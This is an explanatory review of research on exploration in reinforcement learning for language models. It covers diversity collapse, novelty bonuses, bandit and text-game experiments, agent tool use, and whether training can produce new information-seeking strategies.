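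Pass@k can also hide gains, because it measures only the net change. A fall from 69% to 64% could mean that a model stopped solving 5% of the problems, or that it stopped solving 10% and started solving another 5%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) therefore tracked only the problems that a base model had failed in all its attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, even in the kind of run that lowers pass@256 overall.

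The same work grouped problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded and restricted updates to one group at a time. Updates on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's, while updates on easier groups could lower it. Plain GRPO makes no update when all eight attempts fail, so either later attempts at those problems succeeded or the update used more than the comparison among attempts. The result suggests that much of the drop in pass@256 comes from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise recommends letting a model become more certain on easy problems and preserving its entropy on those at the edge of its ability.

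Mazes show a clearer gain in coverage. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images never solved a maze of five or more steps in up to 512 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it could handle about six steps, and it solved roughly 10% of the mazes with two turns, where it had also failed before. Because 512 failures on one maze are compatible with a success rate of half a percent, these results don't establish the paper's conclusion that the base model could not have found a solution in any number of attempts. But the training did make mazes solvable that in practice had not been, whether or not it created a new strategy.

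### Why a higher temperature stops helping

When training has made a model's attempts too similar, raising the sampling temperature may not help. In *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training*, Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026) tried temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 on several models, with up to 16 attempts per problem. Qwen3-4B Instruct solved more problems at higher temperatures, but Qwen3-4B Thinking, which had more reinforcement learning for reasoning, did slightly worse.

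This happens because temperature can only reweight the probabilities the model produces. In the Thinking model, the most likely token typically has over 90% of the probability, and the top two together have over 99%. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, the second most likely token has a probability of 30% in one model and 1% in another. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.6 takes the 30% token from almost nothing to 20%, enough for many attempts to take a different path, but the 1% token reaches only 0.05%.

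This is probably only part of the explanation. The Thinking model already solved 90% of the AIME problems and 99% of another set within 16 attempts, so more varied attempts could solve few additional problems. QwQ-32B, an older reasoning model, benefited from higher temperatures, so the problem doesn't affect every reasoning model.

Tan and colleagues' own remedy, Latent Exploration Decoding, uses the network's last several layers to find alternatives. It reads out a next-token prediction from each of these layers, keeps only the tokens that the final layer ranks highly, and adds up the predictions over different numbers of layers. It then samples from the combination that spreads probability most evenly across tokens. It does this only within the thinking trace, and mostly where the final layer's prediction is uncertain.

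On one AIME problem, the final layer strongly favored "actually" as the next word, while earlier layers gave some probability to "wait". Choosing "wait" led the model to re-examine its approach and find a shortcut. With ordinary decoding, it listed cases one by one until it reached the output length limit.

Across three models and six benchmarks, the method raised average accuracy by 0.67 points with one attempt and 0.92 points with 16. These gains are small, given that one problem on a 30-problem test is worth 3.3 points. The spread in earlier layers may also mean less than the name suggests. Tan and colleagues found it in all the models they examined, and a layer's predictions can be spread out just because the network hasn't finished its computation. Still, using the method to generate attempts during training raised later accuracy with ordinary decoding from 42.0% to 43.1%, so some of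 the alternatives it finds are evidently worth trying.

### Rewarding unfamiliar attempts

Training can instead reward the model for trying something unfamiliar, much as an uncertainty bonus does in a bandit problem. Such a bonus is classically based on counts of past tries. *CDE* (Dai, Song et al., 2025) found that counting works badly for long solutions, because its method of grouping solutions by meaning put most of them into the same few groups.

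They used the model's own surprise instead, defined as the average of −log(probability) over an attempt's tokens. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and the bonus equals the surprise. Two correct attempts with surprises of 0.1 and 0.4 then earn 1.1 and 1.4, while two wrong ones with the same surprises earn −0.9 and −0.6. The unusual correct answer gets the largest reward, and the confident mistake gets the largest penalty. A cap stops the bonus from outweighing correctness.

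With this bonus, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model averaged 50.6% on four mathematics benchmarks, against 48.2% with plain GRPO. On AIME 2024, pass@16 rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, a gain of about two problems. When Dai and colleagues kept the bonus on throughout training instead of ending it partway, the average was no better than with plain GRPO, and pass@16 on AIME 2024 was lower.

A variant of the method is closer to directed exploration. It trains several estimators, each on different data, to predict how well a partial solution will turn out, and adds a bonus where they disagree. This rewards attempts whose value is uncertain, whereas the surprise bonus rewards attempts the model rarely makes. With 4 or 16 estimators, the average was about 2 points higher than with ordinary training using PPO, a related algorithm.

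Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty from the network's internal activity. They average the last layer's activity over an attempt to get a vector h, and calculate

bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of hhᵀ over the group

The constant λ keeps the calculation stable. Suppose λ is 1, three attempts have the two-dimensional vector (1, 0), and a fourth has (0, 1). The first three each get a bonus of 1/4, and the fourth gets 1/2. Rewording a solution should therefore bring little bonus if it hardly changes the activity.

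They added this bonus to GRPO and trained Qwen2.5-7B Instruct. On AIME 2024, the resulting model solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the plain GRPO version did in 256. At large k, plain GRPO solved fewer problems than the starting model, as in Yue and colleagues' tests, while the version with the bonus solved at least as many. Its answers were also less probable under the starting model, and they weren't just nonsense, since the number of problems solved didn't drop.

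Another approach is to change the penalty for moving away from the reference model. When Yue and colleagues added the usual penalty, pass@128 fell sharply, even though the penalty might be expected to protect variety. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, blame the penalty's direction, meaning which model's answers it averages over. The usual penalty averages over the trained model's answers, so an answer that model has stopped giving no longer affects it. Averaging over the reference model's answers instead makes the penalty large whenever training drops one of them. In their tests on mathematics and database queries, such penalties improved both first-attempt accuracy and pass@k.

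### Search inside one attempt

A model can try more approaches within each attempt but fewer across all its attempts. Suppose each of three approaches solves a different third of the problems. A base model that picks one approach at random per attempt solves 33% of problems in one attempt and 98% in ten. A reasoning-trained model that always checks the same two approaches in its thinking trace, then reports whichever works, solves 67% in one attempt and still 67% in ten, because it never tries the third.

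Thinking traces often get longer during reasoning training. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer on average as DeepSeek trained it from a base model using only reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues suggest that training rewards longer reasoning because its finer steps reach the right answer more often. They add that this could also explain why models overthink easy problems, so length is a poor measure of search. A long trace may compare several approaches or stick to one, as the model in Tan and colleagues' example did until it reached its length limit.

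Preserving entropy may help a model search both within a single reasoning trace and across traces. Responses grew steadily longer when Cui and colleagues restrained high-covariance updates, and *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports more exploratory reasoning after adding an entropy term to the training score. To tell the two kinds of search apart, a researcher would have to count the distinct approaches within each trace and how many of them recur in the others.

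## Does rewarding a model in interactive tasks make it explore more?

Rewarding a model in interactive tasks can make it explore more if the information it gathers pays off in time to count towards the reward. Models trained this way usually score better. But in some experiments, much of the improvement came from models choosing good options more reliably once they had found them, so a better score doesn't show that exploration increased.

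### When gathering information pays

A mathematics problem normally contains everything the model needs to solve it. Reasoning training on such problems may reward a model for trying several approaches in its thinking trace, but it can't reward the model for opening files or running experiments, because the problems don't involve either.

In an interactive task, an early action can reveal something that improves later ones. Whether training rewards that action depends on how many of the later payoffs it credits to the action. In the slot-machine example from the beginning, trying machine B lowers the expected payoff of the first pull but raises the expected total over six. Training will favor B if it credits the first pull with everything the player earns from then on, but A if it credits each pull only with its own payoff.

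But interaction alone isn't enough to make a model explore more. Suppose an agent trains in simulated kitchens where the mugs are always in the same cupboard. Going straight to the cupboard earns the full reward, and looking around only takes time. The agent learns to act on what it already believes before finding out how a new environment works, a habit that Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) call premature exploitation in *Look Before You Leap*. They put agents in three text-based worlds with no task and up to 100 steps to look around. Agents trained with rewards for completing tasks often stopped early or kept returning to the same few places.

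### Gemma before and after training

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models on bandits lasting 50 pulls. They measured action coverage, the share of arms a model tries at least once. On ten-armed bandits, the 2-billion-parameter model covered 40% of the arms when it wrote out its reasoning, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models covered 65%. Without written reasoning, all three covered about 25%. Coverage hardly rose after the first ten pulls because the models had settled on the best of the few arms they had tried.

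The researchers then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning, crediting each pull with the rewards that followed it, and tested them on new bandits. Regret fell for both. The smallest model's coverage dropped at first, then rose to about 12 percentage points above its starting level after 30,000 updates. This rise is direct evidence of more exploration, since coverage measures how many arms the model tries, not how many points it earns. But the trained model still left about half the arms untried, and its coverage was lower than that of the 9-billion-parameter model without this training.

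Training increased variety partly by weakening the smallest model's tendency to pick whichever arm appeared most often in the record, even if that arm gave low rewards. When the record contained up to ten repetitions of an arm, training cut the share of such choices from 70% to 35%. The tendency remained strong after long runs of repetition.

Explicit help with exploration had a larger effect. Adding 1 to the reward whenever the model tried a new arm during training raised coverage from 50% to 70% and lowered regret further. Making the model try every arm once at the start also improved its results considerably. This suggests that these models could use information fairly well once they had it, but were mainly weak at collecting it.

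Written reasoning also mattered during training. The 2-billion-parameter model trained without it barely matched the untrained model with it. But when Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned the model on games played by UCB, a bandit algorithm with an uncertainty bonus, it came close to UCB's regret with or without written reasoning. The model evidently needed to reason to discover a good strategy, but not to copy one.

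They also trained the smallest model on tic-tac-toe. Its average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, on a scale where a win counts as 1. The model went from losing nearly every game against a strong search program to drawing on average. The training therefore improves play in games with more structure than a bandit, but these results are weak evidence about information-seeking, because both players can see the whole board.

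### Calculating the right arm and pulling another

A model can correctly calculate which option it should explore and still not choose it. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma to write out the UCB rule, calculate each arm's score and then choose. By their count, the calculation identified the right arm 87% of the time. In 58% of all its choices, the model calculated correctly but took the "greedy" arm, the one with the highest score among those it had already tried. It calculated correctly and chose the arm it had identified in only about 22% of all choices.

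The greedy arm differs from the correct one only when the rule selects an arm the model hasn't tried. So in most of these cases, the model had worked out that it should try a new arm, then chose one it had already tried. The models that Akke and colleagues tested on proteins also failed to act on their stated plans to explore, but they had to come up with new candidates themselves, whereas Gemma only had to name the arm it had just identified by calculation.

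Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows this gap. But they measured the gap precisely in the largest model, while their main training results are for the two smaller ones. Lower regret in the smaller models is consistent with a narrower gap but doesn't measure it.

### Copying an algorithm or learning from reward

Bandits are unusual in having known algorithms that explore well, so a developer can train a model to imitate one. In *EVOLVE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash to predict UCB's next choice from the record. They scored each model by how often it earned significantly more than another model on the same bandit. Flash's score rose from 28% to 66%, above the 60% that the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro reached with its most helpful prompt. UCB scored 91%. Training on games with five arms also helped in harder games with twenty, raising the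 score from 34% to 48%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, compared imitation with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandits lasting 50 pulls, in four ways:

- fine-tuning on worked UCB calculations
- reinforcement learning on the actual payoffs
- reinforcement learning on how close the chosen arm's true average was to the best arm's, which removes the luck from each payoff
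- reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 whenever the model's choice matched UCB's, and 0 otherwise

The last method uses UCB as a teacher but lets the model reach the same choices in its own way. In the larger model, all four methods lowered regret, and the gains carried over to games of 300 pulls, six times as long as those in training. The smaller model improved only with UCB as a teacher.

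Models transferred less consistently to other kinds of payoff. The researchers trained some models on payoffs that vary continuously and others on payoffs of 0 or 1, then tested each group on the other kind. The model trained on worked calculations with payoffs of 0 and 1 did badly in some games with continuous payoffs because it made arithmetic mistakes with negative numbers, which it had never seen in training. The model rewarded for matching UCB performed well after the same switch. Chen and colleagues write that reinforcement learning transfers more reliably than fine-tuning, but this is clearest for models rewarded for matching UCB. The models that learned from payoffs alone had more variable results on unfamiliar bandits.

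### How a greedy player gets a good score

The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter models played 64 games of 300 pulls, with the kind of payoffs they had trained on. "Greedy choices" are pulls of the arm with the highest average payoff so far. The last column counts the games in which the player never pulled the best arm after pull 150.

| Player | Average payoff | Greedy choices | Games that abandoned the best arm |
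|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 65% | 0 |
| Trained on payoffs | 1.01 | 92% | 3 |
| Trained on distance from the best arm | 1.01 | 96% | 4 |
| Fine-tuned on UCB calculations | 1.05 | 96% | 4 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 97% | 6 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 95% | 3 |
| Purely greedy algorithm | 1.01 | 98% | 16 |

The purely greedy algorithm, which never explores on purpose, earned as much reward per pull as the two models that learned without a teacher, so reward alone can't show which of them learned to explore. The greedy algorithm usually found a good arm early and wasted no pulls afterwards, which made up for the quarter of games in which it permanently abandoned the best arm.

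The untrained model had the opposite pattern. It never abandoned the best arm, but about a third of its pulls went to arms that looked worse. Training removed many of those pulls, some of which were probably noise. A model can cut its regret a good deal by choosing less randomly, without favoring uncertain arms more than before.

Chen and colleagues conclude that training makes models more prone to giving up on the best arm. The model rewarded for matching UCB did so in six games, compared with none for the untrained model, which is fairly good evidence for this conclusion. The other trained models gave up on the best arm in three or four games, which is weaker evidence, and no trained model differs from UCB by more than three games.

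The model's written reasoning helps explain the failures. UCB adds a bonus of C√(log t / n) to an arm's average, where t is the total number of pulls and n is the number of pulls of that arm. In 98% of its replies, the model rewarded for matching UCB used C√(log(n + 1) / n) instead. With C = 0.5, the value the researchers used, UCB's bonus for an arm pulled five times is 0.44 at pull 50 and 0.53 at pull 300, so UCB eventually tries the arm again. The model's bonus is 0.30 at both points, so if the arm's first few payoffs were unlucky, the model may never return to it.

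The model still earned reward this way because UCB is itself greedy most of the time. UCB picked the arm with the highest average in 83% of its first 50 pulls and more often after that, so a student can collect most of the reward for matching UCB without learning when to pick a different arm, which is the choice that matters for exploration.

Training made Gemma explore more and Qwen explore less because the untrained models had different faults. Gemma ignored most of its ten arms, so trying more of them raised its reward. Qwen, with only five arms and a summary of past results in its prompt, kept spreading its pulls across the arms, so it gained by concentrating them. Reinforcement learning on payoffs trains a model to do whatever earns more within the length of a training game, which may mean more exploration or less.

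### Practice in many games

Most tasks have no equivalent of UCB for a model to imitate, so *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has a model learn from its own best attempts. The method, PAPRIKA, uses ten groups of text games, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, murder mysteries and a bandit. In each game, the model has a limited number of turns to uncover something hidden.

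The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct play each task many times at a high sampling temperature. They paired the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns with a worse one, then used supervised fine-tuning and a version of DPO to make the better attempts more likely. This is preference tuning on game scores, not reinforcement learning in which the model keeps generating new attempts as it improves. The average success rate across the ten task groups rose by 47% of its original value.

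Rewarding a model for finishing in fewer turns is a sensible way to reward good questions. Suppose 16 topics are equally likely. A yes-or-no question that splits them in half gives one bit of information, so four such questions always identify the topic. Guessing one topic at a time gives about a third of a bit on the first turn and takes more than eight turns on average. PAPRIKA reduced the average number of turns, so the model was probably choosing more informative actions.

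To test transfer, Tajwar and colleagues trained a model on nine groups of games and tested it on the tenth. In the bandit game, the model made 20 pulls and then named the best arm, so the pulls mattered only for the information they gave. Its success rate rose from 42% to 62%, although it had not trained on any bandits. It also improved on most of the other unseen games they report, but hardly at all on Mastermind. Part of the gain may come from better formatting, because in games scored by a program, a wrongly formatted reply counts as a failure, and practice in any of the games could teach the model to follow the format.

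Like reinforcement learning, the method can only strengthen strategies that appear in the model's own attempts, so it relies on high-temperature sampling to make those attempts varied.

### Carrying reward over to the next attempt

Ordinary reinforcement learning for agents treats each attempt at a task, called an episode, separately. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LaMer, a method that gives the model up to three episodes at the same task. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and starts again from the same position, with its earlier attempts and reflections in the prompt. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning because training rewards the model for how well it learns over the series of episodes.

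An action in the first episode gets credit for

G = g₁ + γg₂ + γ²g₃

where g₁ is the reward still to come in that episode, g₂ and g₃ are the rewards from the next two, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent has two episodes. It can go straight for the goal, with a 30% chance of success each time. Or it can spend most of the first episode looking around, which cuts its chance to 10% but raises its chance in the second to 80%. Going straight for the goal is worth 0.3 + γ × 0.7 × 0.3, and looking around is worth 0.1 + γ × 0.9 × 0.8. At γ = 0, the direct approach wins by 0.3 to 0.1. At γ = 0.6, the paper's usual setting, looking around wins by 0.53 to 0.43.

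The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks, with the same number of episodes per update as ordinary reinforcement learning. The figures are success rates in percent, with the strongest ordinary method included for comparison.

| Task | Ordinary, one attempt | Ordinary, three attempts | LaMer, one attempt | LaMer, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
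| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop (online shopping) | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper, LaMer did 8 points worse than the ordinary method on the first attempt and 19 points better by the third, as one would expect from an agent that uses its first attempt to gather information. But a model could also improve by remembering where it had hit a mine, without having deliberately looked for information. In Sokoban, the whole board is visible from the start, so the gain there must come from learning from failed plans, not from uncovering hidden facts.

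Better notes account for part of the improvement. The success rate within three attempts at Minesweeper was 69.5% when the prompt kept only the record of earlier attempts and 80.5% when it kept only the written reflections. Keeping both gave a lower rate than keeping the reflections alone. Jiang and colleagues also found that LaMer's attempts varied more than those of the ordinary trained model, but less than the base model's. The base model rarely succeeded, so varying the attempts isn't enough to solve the task.

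Training with LaMer also helped on new tasks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the researchers trained models on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. LaMer succeeded 81% of the time at cooling an object and putting it away, compared with 58% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 43% for prompting alone. The rates for finding and placing two objects were 50%, 36% and 21%. The test chores were similar to the training chores, which included heating an object and putting it away.

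*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) applies the same idea to search agents, which also did better than agents trained only on final answers. *MAGE* (2026) applies it to games against opponents. It trains agents on the reward from the last episode, so they can use earlier episodes to study their opponent without losing reward.

### More tool calls after training on code

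In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) of the OpenThoughts-Agent project studied a more ordinary training setup. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on another model's coding sessions, then trained it by reinforcement learning on short Python problems, rewarding it only if its finished code passed the tests. They compared how the model behaved on 100 real software bugs from SWE-Bench Verified before and after reinforcement learning.

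| Average per attempt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 31.3 | 40.9 |
| Tool responses | 18.5 | 24.6 |
| Tool errors | 5.9 | 8.8 |
| Self-correcting phrases | 0.63 | 1.14 |
| Tokens of separate thinking | 30 | 65 |

The model fixed 18 bugs that it had failed to fix before and failed on only one that it had previously fixed. Raoof and colleagues describe the change as more exploration. But in the main text of their paper, they describe it as a move from loops of exploratory commands to a compact routine of exploring, patching and submitting, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in tool calls.

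We can't tell from the counts whether the model learned more about each bug. Nearly half of the 6.1 additional responses were errors. Responses without errors rose from 12.6 to 15.8 per attempt, so the model probably saw more of the code or ran more tests. But a tool call can also edit a file or repeat a command, and an error can be informative. The model may also write a self-correcting phrase without changing its approach, or change its approach for reasons other than new evidence.

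A second reinforcement learning run, on freelance-style jobs graded by a language model, had the opposite effect. It reduced tool calls by 8% and self-correcting phrases by 59%, while the model's success rate still rose. The researchers seem to have measured this run on finance questions instead of software bugs, so the different test may explain some of the contrast. The drop in tool calls also may not mean less exploration, because a model that had been stuck in loops of malformed commands could well gather more information with fewer calls.

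The first run also broke down when training continued. Its average reward peaked at about 0.51 and then fell to about 0.13, with around 80% of attempts running out of time. Raoof and colleagues used a version of the model from before this collapse. They call the collapse over-exploration, but as the reward fell, the model made fewer tool calls and did more thinking, so it was getting less information from its environment.

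What a model learns before reinforcement learning also affects the outcome. Fine-tuning on an agent's sessions usually trains the model to predict the agent's commands but not the computer's replies. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) compared this with training models to predict both, and applied the same GRPO training after each. After the usual fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 24.7% of terminal tasks within 16 attempts, and GRPO lowered this to 23.6%, which is within the margin of error. After fine-tuning on both, GRPO raised the share from 22.5% to 27.0%. The model trained on both kept more variety in details such as file paths and command options, and raising the other model's temperature to match its entropy did not close the gap. After GRPO, it solved three more of the 89 tasks than the other model, but did slightly worse on a single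 attempt. The benefit concerns variety across attempts, so it doesn't show that the model investigates more within each one.

### Measuring what an agent finds out

Models don't reliably gain more information by taking more steps. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave leading models three interactive search tasks and found that they often did much worse than simple explore-exploit rules. Allowing more steps helped only a little. Splitting the same number of steps among several separate runs helped more, even though the researchers had shown that, in theory, splitting should bring no gain on these tasks. One plausible reason is that a new run isn't tied to the options the model settled on in an earlier one.

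Ye and colleagues measure exploration by counting an agent's discoveries instead of its actions. For each environment, they list facts that a good explorer should be able to find, such as which rooms it can reach, what objects are there and what each object can do. Their measure, Exploration Checkpoint Coverage, is the share of these facts that an agent reaches or observes, so opening the same drawer again does not raise the score.

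They also check whether the discoveries are useful. The exploring agent writes a summary of what it found, and a separate model, the same one in every test, uses the summary to carry out tasks. If that model does better with one agent's summary than with another's, the difference must come from what the agents found and how they described it.

When Ye and colleagues alternated ordinary task training with sessions that rewarded this coverage directly, agents explored more widely and later completed more tasks. As with the bonus for untried arms in Gemma's training, rewarding exploration directly worked better than relying on the task reward to encourage it. But someone has to decide in advance which facts count, and an agent may learn to collect facts that its task doesn't need. Tajwar and colleagues avoid this by rewarding only success and speed, so an agent gains from asking a question only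 if it helps to solve the problem.

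## Can reinforcement learning produce information-seeking that human text never showed?

Reinforcement learning can make a model routinely use a strategy it rarely tried before, and in controlled experiments it has produced new procedures by combining steps the model could already perform. Nobody appears to have shown that reinforcement learning can produce information-seeking in a language model whose training text contained none. This is hard to test because almost any large collection of human writing contains many examples of people seeking information.

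### Three meanings of "never showed"

One way to find a fault in a program is to delete half the code, see whether the error is still there, and repeat the process on whichever half contains it. The claim that human text "never showed" this strategy could mean that it is:

- **absent**, so no text describes the strategy or records anyone using it
- **described only**, so a manual explains it, but no text follows someone through the steps
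- **rare**, so a few texts follow someone through the steps, among millions that don't

If a strategy is rare in human text, a model will probably try it occasionally, and training can then reward it. If text only describes the strategy, the model first has to turn the description into actions. If the strategy is absent from text, the model would have to find it by accident or by combining other things it can do.

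Models trained on web text are poor subjects for testing the strongest claim, that reinforcement learning can produce information-seeking absent from human text. Debugging logs, question threads and lab reports all record what someone tried, what happened and what they tried next. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the experiments in a scientific paper are still experiments when someone else reads about them. Web text contains so many examples of people seeking information that a developer can hardly ever establish that a particular strategy was absent.

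An original discovery wouldn't prove that reinforcement learning had produced a new way of seeking information either. A model could find a new proof by an old method, such as trying small cases first, and the proof alone wouldn't show where the model got the method.

### How a rare strategy becomes usual

Suppose a search agent does well on hard questions only if it takes three steps: noticing that its first results don't answer the question, writing a different query, and checking the new result against a second source. At the start of training, it takes each step with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others. It then completes all three in about one attempt in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). In a group of 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6%.

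| Chance of each step | All three steps in one attempt | Groups of 64 with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 2.7% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | over 99.9% |

GRPO learns a lot from the few groups that contain a success. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, it scores +7.9 and each failure scores −0.13, whereas if half succeed, each success scores only +1. Each update makes the three steps a little more likely, so later groups contain more successes. Once each step has a probability of 0.5, the agent uses the whole strategy in one of every eight attempts. The agent could already take every step before training, and a few thousand samples from the original agent would have included the full strategy.

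The steps can also improve separately. If some easier questions need only a better second query, the agent will succeed in 10% of its attempts at them from the beginning, and practicing on them will help it with the harder questions.

If each step instead started with a probability of 0.01, the full strategy would appear in one attempt in a million, or about one group in 15,600, and in most training runs the model would learn little from that. If any step had zero probability, the strategy would never appear.

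In the measured cases, the behavior was common enough before training for reinforcement learning to work. A pretrained model in *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reflected on its own work about 0.6% of the time on a mathematics benchmark. At that rate, about a third of groups of 64 attempts would contain an example. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) describes a hard problem on which fewer than 2% of a model's attempts initially mentioned Dirichlet's theorem. During reinforcement learning, the model continued from part of an existing solution that used a different theorem, but it still came to mention Dirichlet's theorem more often, including when it later worked without the partial solution. This is the pattern the calculation predicts, although it comes from only one problem, and mentioning a theorem isn't the same as using it well.

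A group of attempts with no successes also doesn't prove that the model lacks the right strategy. According to *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026), a model typically uses one strategy for most of its attempts at a problem, so a limited number of samples can miss another that would work. The paper's method suggests a strategy in the prompt for some attempts, then trains the model to use the successful strategies without the suggestion.

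The claim about rare strategies is therefore well supported for mathematics. For information-seeking, it fits the results from interactive training, where models rewarded for their own attempts learned to try more arms or ask better questions.

### Why Qwen improved more than Llama

If reinforcement learning depends on what a model samples, two models that tend to sample different behaviors should benefit differently from the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They gave two small base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, the same reinforcement learning. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

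Before training, Qwen was more likely than Llama to check a result, abandon a failing approach, set a subgoal or work backwards from the target, all of which help with this puzzle. During training, its accuracy rose as it checked and backtracked more often.

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the habits caused the improvement by fine-tuning Llama on examples of them, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or beat Qwen. Examples that showed the same habits but reached wrong answers worked just as well, so Llama wasn't simply learning solutions. Longer answers alone weren't enough either, because examples padded with placeholder text left Llama at 30% to 35%. When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking, while the other two declined.

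This is strong evidence that a model's starting habits affect how much it gains from training, but weaker evidence that the habits have to be there first. Training lasted 250 steps, with four attempts per problem, and a strategy that appears once in a thousand attempts would turn up in only 0.4% of groups of four. Such rare strategies might have emerged in a longer run with larger groups.

Gandhi and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the pretraining text. They sorted mathematical web pages by whether they contained the four habits, then had a larger Qwen model rewrite both sets in the same question-and-answer format. They continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from one set or the other. After reinforcement learning, the Llama trained on the set rich in these habits did about as well as the smaller Qwen, while the other Llama improved only a little. But both had started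 from a Llama already pretrained on a huge amount of ordinary text, so the second had still seen the habits, only less often.

Countdown also gives the player all the information at the start, so these habits are ways of thinking, not information-seeking.

### Where "wait" comes from

Reasoning models often write "wait" before they reconsider a step, and some early accounts of reasoning training treated this as something the model had discovered. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word through the training of many open models. They examined 18 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model that almost never used the word. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 still almost never used it. By contrast, 13 of 14 models used it after fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

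The released stages of Olmo 3 show when the word arrives.

| Stage of Olmo 3 7B | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| After the main pretraining | 0.04 |
| After mid-training, which included thinking traces | 4.0 |
| Finished base model | 4.9 |
| After RL-Zero on mathematics | 12.7 |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the use of a word from the training data. *Echo Chamber* (2025) found something similar with small models pretrained on chosen mixtures of mathematical text. Reinforcement learning strengthened one style of answer from the mixture and suppressed the others.

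The 17 models got much better without "wait", though, and Kou and colleagues warn against using the word's frequency as a measure of reasoning. One Qwen3 model was an exception. It began writing sentences such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here" after reinforcement learning, although its base model had used the word once in 434,190 tokens. The researchers suspect that the habit was already latent in the base model. One stage of its pretraining used a larger share of reasoning and synthetic data, but the developers' report doesn't make clear whether this included reasoning traces. Without the full data, nobody can tell whether the habit came from pretraining or first arose during reinforcement learning.

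### Learning to experiment by copying

A model trained by imitation can go beyond the examples it has seen. Lampinen and colleagues built a small world with five variables, some of which affected others. An agent could set each variable and see how the others changed. After five such tests, it had to make one particular variable as large as possible.

The agent received no reward while learning and only imitated an expert that tested every variable and then chose the best action. In all the training examples, changing variable D had no effect on variable E. In the test, D was an important cause of E, and the agent had to discover this and use it. It did, and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value so far.

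In a harder version, only five of ten variables mattered, and a cue showed the agent which ones. The agent learned to test only the relevant variables, including for combinations that had never appeared in training.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. It had to find out whether color, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. Its prompt contained four worked examples covering two of the three possibilities, and it could then experiment to identify the third. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

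A model can therefore learn from text how to experiment, then use experiments to find facts that the text didn't contain. This supports the view that later reinforcement learning can draw out an ability the model already has. But the expert in the examples always experimented before acting, so the result doesn't show that a model can invent this strategy.

Lampinen and colleagues also cite earlier agents that learned to run such tests by reinforcement learning, without an expert to imitate. Reinforcement learning can evidently teach experimentation without examples, at least in small environments where random actions are sometimes informative. A language model choosing among all possible commands and queries is much less likely to find a useful test by chance.

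### New skills from old ones

One reason to think reinforcement learning can produce new behavior is that a model can combine familiar steps in ways it has never seen. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues invented 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated letters, turning "aab" into "ab", and func_15 puts marks around each letter, turning "ab" into "«a»«b»". They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct until it could apply each function from its name alone. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that nested one function inside another, such as func_15(func_16("aab")), and rewarded only correct answers.

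The test combined functions that had not appeared during reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on four, although the model had trained on no more than two nested functions. Reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy near zero for three or more.

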